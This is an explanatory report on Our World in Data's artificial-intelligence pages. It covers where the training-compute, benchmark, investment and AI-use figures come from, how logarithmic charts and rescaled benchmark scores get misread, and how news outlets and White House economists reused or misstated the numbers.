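# Our World in Data's AI pages as a public reference: how they are used and criticised

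## What are Our World in Data's AI pages, and who relies on them?

Our World in Data is a free, non-profit website that publishes charts, data and essays about large global problems such as poverty, disease, war and climate change. Artificial intelligence is one of its more than 120 topics. Researchers at the University of Oxford contribute the science, and the charity Global Change Data Lab owns and runs the site, according to the site's *About* page. Max Roser founded the site, began work on it in 2011 and still edits it. He also holds a chair at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, according to the site's *Professor Max Roser* page. Grants and reader donations pay for the work. Some grants are for particular topics, but the organisation says in its *Frequently asked questions* that no funder controls what it publishes.

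Most of the numbers on the site come from other organisations. Staff take figures from a data provider, the organisation that collected or estimated them, then tidy them, chart them and write an explanation. The result is a secondary dataset, meaning the publisher did not collect the numbers itself. The providers for most topics are bodies like the World Health Organization and the World Bank, but for AI they are mainly a research organisation called Epoch AI and a few companies.

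### The topic page, the charts and the essays

The AI material has three parts, and the topic page, Our World in Data's *Artificial Intelligence*, ties them together. Its authors are Edouard Mathieu, Charlie Giattino, Veronika Samborska and Max Roser. The suggested citation is dated 2023, but they have kept adding to the page since. In the introduction, they write that a small group of entrepreneurs and engineers now decides how AI develops, and that they want their work to "help change this status quo" by drawing in the wider public.

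The AI pages also include interactive charts, which are among more than 14,000 on the whole site. A chart's data page gives the provider's description of the numbers, the date of the last update, notes on what Our World in Data changed, download links and a citation. People who see the chart pasted into a slide or a news story see almost none of this information.

The third part is a set of six essays. Roser wrote the first five, which came out within four months. *The brief history of artificial intelligence* appeared on 6 December 2022, and *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, which argues that the public should get involved, followed on 15 December. *AI timelines* (7 February 2023) collects forecasts of when human-level or transformative AI will exist. Human-level AI could do roughly the range of intellectual tasks humans do, and transformative AI would change the world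 as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. An essay on technology over the long run followed on 22 February, and one on investment, *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development*, on 29 March. Samborska wrote the sixth, *Scaling up* (20 January 2025), which explains how larger models, more data and more computation made AI systems more capable.

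The charts can be more current than the essays, which matters for anyone who cites them. Staff fetched the latest figures for the computation chart from Epoch AI on 26 November 2026. Roser last edited the history essay in October 2024, changing only grammar and layout, so it still says that AI systems cannot yet produce long, coherent texts. That was a fair description in December 2022 but is now badly out of date, and the only warning for readers who arrive through a link is the date at the top.

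### Training compute, FLOP and benchmarks

The AI charts rely heavily on measures of how much computation went into building a system and how well it performs on tests.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. People easily confuse training compute with FLOP per second, but the first is a total, like the distance a car has driven, and the second is a speed. The totals are so large that the essays count in petaFLOP, or units of 10^15 FLOP. In the history essay, Roser puts Google's 2022 language model PaLM at 2.5 billion petaFLOP. AlexNet, the image-recognition system with the largest training compute up to 2012, took 470 petaFLOP. PaLM's total is about 5.3 million times as large, which is why the chart uses a logarithmic scale, where equal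 distances represent equal multiplications.

Where does such a number come from? Sometimes the developer publishes it. Often nobody does, and Epoch AI has to estimate it. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* reproduces Epoch AI's account of how. If the size of the model and of its training data are known, the analysts count the operations that training must have needed. If they know the hardware instead, they can multiply:

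training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of a chip × share of peak speed achieved

Samborska's essay gives the example of a high-end graphics card, the Nvidia RTX 3090, which would complete about 1.1 million petaFLOP in a year at full capacity. That is about 35 trillion operations a second. The largest model on record at the time had taken 50 billion petaFLOP, so a single card would have needed about 45,000 years. Real chips do not run at full capacity all year, and the last term in the formula is usually an assumption, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can.

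When both methods fail, the analysts estimate from the training budget or work backwards from the model's performance. They grade each record by confidence. With 90% probability, they expect the true value to lie within a factor of 3 either way for a "confident" record, 10 for a "likely" one and about 31 for a "speculative" one. Two dots can look the same on the chart even when the error factor for one is about ten times that for the other.

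A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score AI systems. The best-known benchmark chart in the essays compares AI with people in several domains, including handwriting recognition and language understanding. Because the tests have different scoring systems, the chart rescales the results so that the first AI result in each domain is −100 and the human result is zero. If the first system scored 40 points on a test and people scored 80, a linear rescaling would put a later system with 60 points at −50 and one with 90 points at +25. A line that crosses zero therefore means that an AI system outscored the people who took that test. Roser adds in an endnote that models can fail in surprising ways outside such tests.

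### How a chart gets made

The computation chart uses data from Epoch AI, which tracks more than 3,700 machine-learning models going back to the 1950s. Where it can, Epoch AI records each model's developer, publication date, size, training data and training compute. It marks a model as "notable" if the model improved on the state of the art, was heavily cited, had over a million monthly users, had historical significance, or cost more than $1 million to train. The chart therefore shows only the models that Epoch AI selects.

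Our World in Data then downloads the dataset and processes it. Depending on the data, this can mean standardising country names, converting units, calculating amounts per person or rewriting labels. For the compute chart, Our World in Data, not Epoch AI, made one small and reasonable choice that is described on the data page. Epoch AI may list several methods for how it found a model's figure. If "Reported" is among them, Our World in Data colours the dot as reported by the developer. It colours every other dot as an Epoch AI estimate, including the few for which Epoch AI has not yet recorded a method.

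Our World in Data does less to the source data in its chart of AI use, *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The figures come from Microsoft, which estimates use in each country from activity on its own software and scales the result up. Our World in Data took the world figure directly from Microsoft's report because a simple average of the countries would not reproduce it. The investment data originally come from Quid, a company that tracks funding deals.

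Each data page summarises this work in its source line. The compute data come from Epoch AI "with major processing by Our World in Data", the Microsoft data "with minor processing". The distinction affects licensing, because Our World in Data counts data with "major processing" as its own product and releases them under its own licence, while other data stay under the provider's terms. This is slightly odd for the compute figures, since Epoch AI did the estimating, though the suggested citation puts Epoch AI's name first.

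### Why the material travels

Our World in Data deliberately makes its charts and writing easy to copy. It publishes them under a Creative Commons BY licence, which lets anyone use, distribute and reproduce them, including commercially, as long as they give credit. Newspapers, ministries and teachers who want a good chart usually face obstacles such as a fee or an unanswered email, but they can use these charts without paying or asking permission.

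Republishing a whole essay comes with a few more conditions. The republisher must include a set line ("Originally published by ... at Our World in Data"), link to the original, and leave the text alone apart from small adjustments of time, place and house style. They must also not present the essay as support for a position its authors did not intend. The FAQ still describes the charting code as open source, but the current site footer puts the code under a custom licence and requires permission for reuse.

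The charts and data are also technically easy to reuse. A reader can save a chart as an image, download the numbers as a spreadsheet file, or pull them into Excel, Python or R with a line or two of code that the data page supplies. Any website can embed the interactive chart, either as a live version that changes whenever Our World in Data updates the numbers or as an archived version that never changes. A journalist who embeds the live version may find a year later that the chart no longer matches the article.

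The pages also provide ready-made citations, which help readers credit the source and record which version they used. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025), in a copy archived on 17 April 2026, names the source as "Epoch AI (2025)" and gives one title for the original dataset. By December 2026, the companion page on reported and estimated compute named "Epoch AI (2026)" and gave a different title. A citation that names only "Our World in Data" omits these details.

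### Reprints and news media

The most visible use is republication. Singularity Hub and Freethink, which both cover technology, have run Roser's essays. Singularity Hub published the timelines essay in December 2022. The original now shows a later date, but the essay's text gives November 2022 as the time of writing.

The World Economic Forum, which holds the annual Davos meeting, ran at least two of them. Its editors put summary points above the text, and a hurried reader may read only those. In the reprint of the history essay, the World Economic Forum (2022) told readers that by 2040 "there will likely be a transformative AI system", and attributed the prediction to Roser. Roser was reporting an estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, not making a prediction of his own. Cotra put the probability at 50%, and Roser stresses in an endnote how uncertain Cotra considered the estimate.

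The timelines essay, reprinted as Roser's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023), has the opposite problem, because its summary weakens a survey result. According to one summary point, 90% of experts believe it "plausible" that the AI transformation could happen within 100 years. In the survey, 90% of the 356 experts who answered gave a date within the next century by which they saw an even chance of human-level AI, which is a stronger and narrower claim. The editors made one essay bolder and the other vaguer, but left the careful wording further down in place. The Forum also offers its articles under a stricter licence that forbids commercial use and adaptations, so a reader's rights to the same essay depend on where they find it.

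Others take a single chart or number. TIME magazine redrew the compute chart and credited both sources, as "Epoch via Our World in Data". Human Progress' *Training computation of notable AI has doubled every six months* quotes a short Our World in Data text for the growth rate, which was a doubling about every 21 months before deep learning took off around 2010 and has been a doubling roughly every six months since. The passage also compares AlexNet with Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which used 100 million times more training computation 11 years later. This citation supports the claim that developers use far more computation than before, but does not by itself show how much better the systems have become.

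### Government economists

The most important documented user is the White House. In January 2026, its Council of Economic Advisers published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a survey of AI's economic effects that credits Our World in Data in two figures.

Figure 2 shows outside funding for privately held AI companies from 2013 to 2024. The Council cites it for $94 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2024, but later in the same report the Council gives $109 billion, from another source. Figure 12 shows the number of "large-scale" AI systems, those trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, by country. The Council cites Our World in Data for 154 American systems out of 331 worldwide, or 47%.

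The report uses both numbers to support its broader finding that the United States comes first on most AI measures, China second and the European Union third. The investment figure supports this well enough. The count of systems supports it less well, because the Council places it under the heading "Performance". The number of big models a country's developers have trained measures activity and resources but does not show whose models work best, and the Council itself notes that the gap between each country's best models is relatively small.

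The same figures appeared again in April 2026, in the White House's Economic Report of the President. Its fifth chapter, *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, prints them as Figures 5-2 and 5-12 with the same totals, and mixes up the two Our World in Data references between the text and the figures. This is one use published twice, so it should be counted once in any citation count.

The White House citations are limited evidence of reliance on Our World in Data's AI pages. The Council went directly to Epoch AI for its main chart of training compute and for several others, so it did not depend on Our World in Data for access to such numbers. A third citation of the site, in the January report, concerns mobile phones in developing countries and has nothing to do with the AI pages. The policies that the chapter describes, including the AI Action Plan and executive orders of July and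 December 2025, came before either report, and neither report gives any reason to think the charts shaped those policies.

### Classrooms and online debate

Evidence of use in teaching is more limited. At Aurora University in Illinois, Phillips Library's *History of AI* forms part of a guide to ChatGPT and higher education. The librarians link to Roser's history essay and reproduce its charts on language and image recognition and on training compute, with the authors' names and the licence. They use the charts to show that AI has developed quickly in the last few decades, a general point that both charts support.

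Our World in Data says that many teachers use its work, from primary school to postgraduate level, and it runs a Teaching Hub with slides and notes. It also points to CORE Econ, a set of economics textbooks that feature its interactive charts. These statements are about the site as a whole, and CORE Econ's use of its charts does not show that economics students see the AI ones. Use in talks is even harder to trace, because a chart saved as an image for a slide leaves hardly any public record.

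People who argue about AI risk have shared the timelines essay in particular. On 7 February 2023, the date given on the essay, Aldred (2023) posted a link to it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, where AI risk is a constant subject. The post reproduces the essay's large chart of forecasts and its two conclusions, that experts disagree widely and that many nevertheless expect human-level AI within a century. Readers' votes gave the post a score of 101.

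That is a respectable score. Aldred explained that the post was part of an effort to have relevant outside material linked and tagged on the forum, and did not use the essay to win an argument. A citation of this kind shows that the essay reached people who already cared about the question, but the vote count doesn't show whether it changed anyone's forecast.

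## What do the logarithmic charts show, and how are they misread?

The compute chart that TIME redrew has publication dates along the bottom and training compute on a logarithmic vertical axis. The distance from 1 to 10 on that axis is the same as the distance from 1 million to 10 million, whereas on an ordinary linear axis every centimetre adds the same amount.

The doubling every six months or so since about 2010 amounts to fourfold growth a year. Four is about 10^0.6, so each year raises the trend by 0.6 of a tenfold step. Ten years raise it by six steps, or about a million times (4^10 = 1,048,576). The same history looks very different on the two kinds of axis:

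| Years before the latest value | Height on a linear axis, as a share of the latest value | Distance below the latest value on a log axis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.6 tenfold steps |
| 2 | 6% | 1.2 tenfold steps |
| 5 | 0.1% | 3 tenfold steps |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 6 tenfold steps |

Early systems would be indistinguishable from zero on a linear chart. If the axis were as tall as Mount Everest, with the largest model of January 2025 at the top, AlexNet's dot would be less than a tenth of a millimetre from the bottom.

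A log axis also turns a constant growth rate into a straight line and a change of rate into a bend. In Our World in Data's history essay, Roser says each grid line marks a 100-fold increase. Before 2010, when compute doubled about every 20 months, the trend took about 11 years to climb from one grid line to the next. Since then it has taken a little over three years. On a linear axis, nobody could see that bend. The line would look flat and then shoot up, and the surge would always seem to have started a year or two before the chart was drawn.

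Logarithmic charts make recent increases look small. If a quantity grows fourfold each year, the latest year's increase makes up three quarters of the current total, but it takes up only 7.5% of the height of a chart that spans eight tenfold steps.

### How far off can a dot be?

A log axis also makes errors look small. If Epoch AI's estimate for a model is five times too high, the dot moves up by 0.7 of a tenfold step, which is easy to overlook but equals about 14 months of growth on this trend. Epoch AI's error range is a factor of 3 in either direction for a "confident" record (nine or ten months of growth), a factor of 10 for a "likely" one (about 20 months), and a factor of 31 for a "speculative" one (about two and a half years).

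Our World in Data reproduces Epoch AI's examples for each confidence grade. An estimate is "confident" if the developer has disclosed how many chips it used and for how many days. It is "likely" if the number of chips comes from a detailed leak or from an engineer talking on a podcast. A "speculative" figure may come from the compute of other models with similar abilities, which makes it unsuitable as independent evidence that more compute produces more ability. The grade also covers the model's size and training data and reflects the least certain of the three figures, so some compute figures are more certain than their grade suggests.

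The long-run trend holds up fairly well despite errors in the estimates. Compute rose by about eight orders of magnitude between AlexNet and the largest model of January 2025, and errors in both directions mostly scatter the dots around the trend line. Errors in a single direction are worse, but even if every recent estimate were five times too high, growth over the past decade would still be about 3.4-fold a year instead of fourfold. The chart is much less reliable for ranking two recent models whose dots are close together.

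In April 2026, Our World in Data's version of the chart by domain carried only a short warning that the figures came from AI literature "albeit with some uncertainty". The newer version shows reported and estimated compute in separate colours, so readers can see which dots are estimates.

### What happens when people read log charts?

The best evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when newspapers routinely printed log charts of cases and deaths. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed about 2,000 US residents the country's death toll up to 18 April 2020. A randomly chosen half saw it on a linear scale and the rest on a log scale. The researchers then asked in which of two weeks deaths had increased more, and 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the log group. The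 log curve was flattening, so the earlier week looked steeper although more people died in the later one. For a similar question about an invented disease, the regression results imply that about 92% answered correctly with the linear scale and 10% with the log scale.

The log group also made worse forecasts. On average, it predicted 71,250 deaths a week later, while the linear group predicted 63,429. The true figure was 54,256. Both groups were about equally confident in their answers.

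Some of the misreading may come from the particular chart used in the experiment. Mother Jones' *Chart Trivia* (2020) welcomed the result but objected that the log axis started at 0.1, which left an empty tenfold step below the first death. The researchers summarised their experiment in *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), and in replies to its readers they accepted that people might do better with other questions or a different log chart.

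Other experiments found an advantage for log scales. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, recruited 122 volunteers through social media and explained log scales to them. The volunteers saw the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and estimated the number of cases on day 30. They did worst with linear charts whose axis ran far above the data, badly underestimating the growth. With log charts, they were close to the right answer when cases grew by about 31% a day. But at the fastest growth rates, they did no better with log charts than with linear charts whose axis fitted the data.

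Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, offer a convincing way to reconcile these results, which is that reading a chart and forecasting from it are different tasks. They gave 95 students in Lithuania charts of imaginary outbreaks in three countries, again on either a linear or a log scale:

| Task | Correct with linear scale | Correct with log scale |
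|---|---|---|
| Read one day's value | 86% | 42% |
| Say when cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Say which country's path a third would follow | 60% | 96% |

In the first task, the point lay halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000, where the value is about 300, but many students answered 500, as they would on a linear axis. Computer science students did no better than language students. After two slides of explanation, the share of correct answers to the second question rose from 42% to 73% among language students and 96% among computer science students. The researchers had also added more labels and grid lines to the charts by then, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement.

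It is much less clear whether the scale changes people's opinions. Ryan and Evers (2020), in *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, found that log charts made people see COVID-19 as less dangerous and support intervention less, and that education reduced the effect without removing it. But Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, showed 2,500 Canadians a linear chart, a log chart or no chart, and found essentially no difference in support for confinement. More than half of the participants already gave the highest possible score. Romano and colleagues report effects on policy views, but these appear only after adjusting for other answers, including whether people had understood the chart, which the scale itself had influenced. Without that adjustment, their two groups did not differ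 significantly on any of the policy questions.

None of these people looked at an AI chart, so the percentages don't carry over to Our World in Data's readers, though those readers probably make the same basic mistake. On the compute chart, two successive five-year periods of fourfold annual growth look like equal climbs, but the second adds about a thousand times as many operations as the first. The mistake may be more common here, since most people have some sense of what 10,000 deaths means but none of what 10^24 FLOP means. On the other hand, the compute line has not been flattening in the way that misled people about COVID-19.

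A log chart helps readers see where the trend would lead if it continued, but it is not evidence that it will continue. In an endnote to the history essay, Roser cites Epoch AI researchers who expected growth in compute to fall back to its slower, pre-2010 pace at some point, most likely in the early 2030s. These experiments suggest that readers need explanations like that endnote and the sentence about 100-fold grid lines, but both are lost when someone copies only the chart.

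### When compute is on the horizontal axis

Some charts plot a test score against compute, with compute on a log scale along the horizontal axis. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that this reverses the usual distortion. A log vertical axis makes exponential growth look like a straight line, so it understates the growth. With a log horizontal axis, a steadily rising line means that each equal gain in score requires multiplying the compute, so the chart makes the system look better than it is.

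If a score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, going from 40 to 50 points takes 10 times the compute, and going from 40 to 80 takes 10,000 times. When compute is plotted on a log axis, those four tenfold increases have equal width, so the line rises steadily.

Ord criticises the charts that accompanied OpenAI's o1 and o3. Both models score better when they use more computation to answer each question. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy, o3 scored 88% and o1 scored 32%. But the high-compute version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much computation as the low-compute version of o1. It cost about $3,000 per puzzle, and an untrained person would do the same job for $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for this test, and the chart had no results for the two models at the same cost. In January 2025, Ord estimated that a thousandfold gap would take five years to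 close if costs kept falling about fourfold a year, as they had been. The point about the axis does not depend on whether that rate continues.

Experts can misread logarithmic charts too. In a post on Springer Nature Communities, a scientist who teaches ecology recalls reviewing a paper whose "brilliant authors" had misinterpreted its central linear-log graph.

The criticism does not apply to Our World in Data's main compute chart, where the log scale is on the vertical axis. The closest match is the chart listed as "Performance on knowledge tests vs. training computation". When compute is on a log scale, Ord's arithmetic applies fully to this chart, and a straight line would mean that equal gains in score needed ever larger increases in compute.

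Ord's other complaints apply less well to Our World in Data's charts. OpenAI's first o1 chart had no numbers on its compute axis, whereas Our World in Data publishes the figures behind its charts. The costs also differ, because the $3,000 in Ord's example buys the answer to one puzzle, but a developer pays for training once and can spread the expense over every later use. A thousandfold rise in training compute could therefore be worth paying for in a model with a billion users.

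### Why more compute is not the same as more capability

The compute chart in the history essay is titled "As training computation has increased, AI systems have become more powerful". Both parts of the title are true, but the vertical axis measures only the amount of arithmetic used to train each model, not how powerful the model is.

Roser names algorithms and training data as the other two main drivers of capability, and adds in an endnote that the compute needed for a given level of performance has been falling exponentially. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, the dots for two models that appeared two years apart and used the same compute would be at the same height, but the later model would perform as if it had used nine times as much.

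Samborska makes the strongest case for a link between scale and performance in Our World in Data's essay *Scaling up*, arguing that much of the recent improvement in AI came from making systems larger, and that larger systems with more data and compute "tend to perform better" even without substantial changes to the algorithms. Since 2010, training data has doubled every nine to ten months and the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, about every year. Training compute is roughly the product of the two, so it has grown faster than either. For the same reason, a reader cannot tell from a chart of compute alone which input was responsible for an improvement.

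Our World in Data's *Performance on knowledge tests (MMLU)* (2024) covers 25 language models from 2019 to 2023 on a benchmark with questions from 57 subjects. Twelve of the models come from three families, Gopher, LLaMA and PaLM, each with several sizes. Comparisons within a family are the most informative because one developer built the models in broadly similar ways, so they differ mainly in size. But the data don't include models from the past three years, and because scores cannot exceed 100%, they must eventually level off however much compute a developer adds.

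Samborska also writes that some abilities appear abruptly. For example, language models struggled with three-digit addition until they reached a certain size, and then could do it easily. She worries that harmful behaviour might appear just as suddenly. In an endnote, she adds that some researchers think the jump may come from how the tests are scored. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit answer and gives no credit unless every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time will almost never score. At 80% per digit it gets about 11% of the answers right, and at 95% about 60%. The score can therefore stay near zero and then rise sharply even though the underlying skill improves steadily. Readers who skip the endnotes will miss this explanation, which matters a good deal for the warning about sudden dangers.

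## What is lost when the numbers come from other people's datasets?

How tests are scored matters just as much for Our World in Data's best-known benchmark chart, which compares AI systems with people. Its numbers passed through two other publications before they reached the site. The original figure was meant to show that such tests were poor measures of ability, but most of that argument was lost as the numbers were republished.

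### From a warning to a chart of progress

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues drew the first version of the chart in *Dynabench* (2021). AI systems once took decades to pass the human score on a standard test, but by 2021 they often took only a few years. The researchers called this saturation, because a test can't measure much further progress once the best systems match people. They warned that models had beaten people only by "the narrow criteria used to define human performance" and still failed on simple examples.

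Part of their evidence came from a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The best models got more than 90% right on two standard tests, but no more than 50% on later sets of questions that people wrote to fool a model. Guessing would get about a third right. Those later questions were chosen because models fail on them, so the 50% understates how well models do in ordinary use. But a reader who sees only the standard tests would not know about the gap.

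This objection is to a whole type of test. It predates Our World in Data's chart but applies to it too, because the chart uses the same tests.

Three of the researchers and a new co-author updated the figure in 2023 in *Plotting Progress in AI*, a blog post for the company Contextual AI. They called the old plot "hopelessly outdated" and added newer tests for language models. They also wrote that people's ability to gauge what AI can do "has never been worse". Leaderboards that supposedly reported the same thing, they noted, had ranked language models very differently.

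Our World in Data took its numbers from that post in April 2024. Its page *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) has 12 lines, one for each test, and no warning about what the tests miss. The page's descriptions of the tests are often more generous than the researchers' own. It describes GLUE, a set of language tasks, as highlighting "the general capabilities of AI in understanding human language", whereas Kiela and colleagues used GLUE as an example of a test that models had mastered without having such capabilities. Roser's endnote about failures outside tests is in the history essay, not on the data page.

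The page also gives the title of the 2021 paper as its source, but the full citation underneath is for the 2023 post. A reader who looks up the paper to check the "complex reasoning" line won't find that test in it.

### What does crossing zero mean?

The formula, with Contextual AI's scale of −1 to 0 multiplied by 100, is:

scaled score = 100 × (score − human score) ÷ (human score − first score)

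The "first score" is the best result in the paper that introduced the test. Suppose the first score was 40 on test A and people scored 80, while on test B the first score was 85 and people scored 90. A system that beats people by one point gets 100 × (81 − 80) ÷ (80 − 40) = +2.5 on test A, but 100 × (91 − 90) ÷ (90 − 85) = +20 on test B. If both tests are out of 100, the line can't rise above +50 for test A or +200 for test B.

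Heights above zero and slopes are therefore not comparable between lines. The value −100 stands for a digit-reading system from 1998 on one line and for a language model from the early 2020s on another. The lines can also show different systems, so several lines above zero don't mean that any one system beats people at all of those tasks.

Zero on Our World in Data's chart always marks a human score, but the date when AI passes it can shift by years depending on which people are used for comparison. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical method that puts many models and tests on a common scale, and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human results to it. On technical and scientific tests, according to the lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, the best models passed average people in late 2022, skilled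 generalists in early 2024 and experts in the relevant field in 2025. A single human line can represent only one of these groups, and Our World in Data's page does not state which one it represents on each test.

### One test, one ability

Our World in Data's staff also replaced the names of the tests with names of abilities:

| Test | What it contains | Label on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits to identify | Handwriting recognition |
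| GSM8K | School-level maths word problems | Math problem-solving |
| HellaSwag | Scenarios to continue | Predictive reasoning |
| SuperGLUE | A harder set of language tasks than GLUE | Nuanced language interpretation |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Tasks on which earlier models did worse than people | Complex reasoning |

Most readers have never heard of HellaSwag, so it makes sense to give benchmarks plainer names, and Our World in Data explains each choice on the data page. But the labels are much broader than the tests. Even "handwriting recognition" is too broad for a test that contains only digits. "Math problem-solving" could mean anything from school arithmetic to research, and a system can do very well at the first while failing at the second.

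"Complex reasoning" is the least convincing label. The tasks in BIG-Bench Hard were chosen from a larger collection because they were difficult for models, so some of the human lead at the start of the line comes from that selection. A rise on the line shows that models have improved on those tasks, which is good evidence about reasoning but far from a measure of complex reasoning in general.

### Scores that end in 2023

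In December 2026, the chart still ended in 2023. Staff last updated it on 2 April 2024 and expect the next update on 3 January 2027. The underlying record, Our World in Data's *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024), changed as recently as August 2026, but its scores were no newer. Contextual AI had called its own figure hopelessly outdated after two years.

The missing three years of data make AI look less capable than it is, even though the broad labels overstate what the tests can establish. In 2023, BIG-Bench Hard was the one newer language test on which models still scored well below people. Someone who sees the chart today might conclude that people are still much better than AI at complex reasoning.

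New scores on the same tests would not help much. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, with higher rates among older ones. Expert-curated tests held up better, but tests with private questions did not.

Some of Our World in Data's newer charts have no line for human performance. *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* gives only the percentage of 300 advanced mathematics problems that each model solves. Many of the problems might take specialists hours or days. Models get no partial credit, and they can write and run code as they work. The page discloses that OpenAI, whose models are among those tested, paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

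A percentage of problems solved is easier to interpret than a score showing how far a model is from an unnamed group of people, but it goes out of date just as fast. A copy archived in April 2026 showed data from January. Benjamin Todd notes in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September.

### Other versions of the same figure

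The White House printed a version of the chart in the 2024 Economic Report of the President, as Figure 7-2 of *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence*. It covers six tests up to 2020. Its wording closely matches Our World in Data's, including the identical sentence "Human performance, as the benchmark, is set to zero." But the credits list Hutson (2022), Kiela and colleagues (2021), and the Council of Economic Advisers' own calculations. Because all these charts derive from the 2021 figure, the shared wording doesn't show where the Council got it, and the chart should not count as a documented use of Our World in Data.

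The Council keeps more of the original caution than Our World in Data's data page does. Its chart legend names both the test and the ability, as in "MNIST (handwriting recognition)". Next to the chart, the Council warns of "serious concerns" about such benchmarks and cites two critiques. Burnell and colleagues object to how benchmarks combine many results into one score. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the choice of scoring method can make steady progress look sudden, a problem Samborska also mentions in her endnote on three-digit addition.

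Other people who reused the 2021 data also restated some of the caveats. Ruder's *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* reprints the figure and adds that abilities such as general question answering are "far from being solved". ZME Science wrote that AI was in some ways "exceeding human cognition", which is too strong, but soon added that AI can fail spectacularly outside tests and that many benchmarks are poor guides to real-world performance.

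### $94 billion or $109 billion?

The White House was less careful with Our World in Data's investment figures. In January 2026, its Council of Economic Advisers gave two figures for private AI investment in the United States in 2024, $94 billion and $109 billion. These are almost certainly the same estimate in dollars of different years. Both come from the funding tracker Quid, through Stanford University's AI Index.

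The lower figure is in constant dollars, meaning amounts adjusted for inflation to the prices of one chosen year. Our World in Data's *Global total private investment in AI* (2025) gives the unit as "constant 2021 US$" and explains that staff made the adjustment with the US Consumer Price Index. That index averaged 270.970 in 2021 and 313.689 in 2024, according to figures from the Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency. The conversion is therefore:

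$109 billion × 270.970 ÷ 313.689 = $94.2 billion

The Council labelled its chart only "Billions (USD)". The only clue that the figures are adjusted for inflation is that the list of sources includes the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the price index. Anyone who compared the chart's 2024 value with a later value in current dollars would mistake about 16% inflation for growth. The problem will get worse, because Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026) extends the series to 2025 but still uses 2021 dollars.

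Our World in Data acknowledges the limits of the adjustment. No price index exists for the things AI companies buy, and some crucial AI technology has become much cheaper. Adjusting for consumer prices shows what else investors could have bought with the money, but not how much AI it paid for.

The figures also leave out publicly traded companies and companies' internal spending on research or data centres, so they understate total spending on AI. The Council told readers that the chart covers only private companies with funding above $1.5 million, but not that it excludes internal spending. Nothing suggests that the Council meant to mislead anyone, since the larger figure would have served its argument better.

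### "About equal to GPT-3"

The Council's text also wrongly describes the 154 American models, out of 331 worldwide, as "of size about equal to GPT-3", OpenAI's language model from 2020. The note under its chart correctly defines them as models with training compute above 10^23 FLOP.

That threshold is a minimum. The largest model on record in January 2025 used about 500 times that much compute, but it counts as one system, just like a model that barely qualifies. According to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2025), the threshold corresponds to training costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars or more". The Council cites an Epoch AI estimate that the 2025 model Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train. A reader who assumed that all 331 models were about the same size would greatly overestimate how well the count measures national strength.

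The definition was available to anyone who wanted it, and the investment firm BOND kept it when using the same chart in 2025, explaining that a model is "large-scale" if its confirmed training compute exceeds the threshold.

Our World in Data's own explanation of how it counts countries is less clear. The short description refers to the location of the authors' "primary organization", which suggests one country per model, but under the processing notes, a model whose authors work at institutions in several countries can count for each of them. National shares can therefore sum to more than 100%. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) has a separate total for all systems, which is more reliable than adding up the countries. The count may also omit secretive models, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

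### When only one organisation has the data

For some charts, Our World in Data depends on a single provider whose figures outsiders can't easily check. The site's figures for AI use by country come from Microsoft, which mainly observes people on Windows desktops and tablets. Microsoft then adjusts for how common those devices are, how much internet use happens on phones, and how many users share data. The estimates are likely to be weakest where most people go online by phone, because the results there depend more on the adjustment.

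For countries with too little data, Microsoft uses the regional average. Our World in Data warns that this affects many countries in sub-Saharan Africa, several of which have identical values. On a world map, these averages look like measurements. A journalist who ranked those countries, or wrote that two neighbours had adopted AI at the same pace, would be reporting an assumption. The regional average may also overstate adoption if the countries with little data are those where fewer people own computers.

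The definition of "use" is also loose. Anyone who visited one of 19 AI tools even once during the period counts as a user, so the figures don't separate people who tried a chatbot once from those who use one every day. Microsoft's own Copilot is among the 19, which gives the company a commercial interest in the subject, though not necessarily in any particular country's number.

A provider can also disappear, as Papers with Code did. It was a free website that linked research papers to their code and kept leaderboards of the best results on each benchmark. Three charts that look independent drew on it. Our World in Data's *ImageNet* (2024), which shows how accurately AI systems label images, takes its data from the site. Contextual AI used it to find results for the human-comparison figure, and Epoch AI used it to help find models for the count by country.

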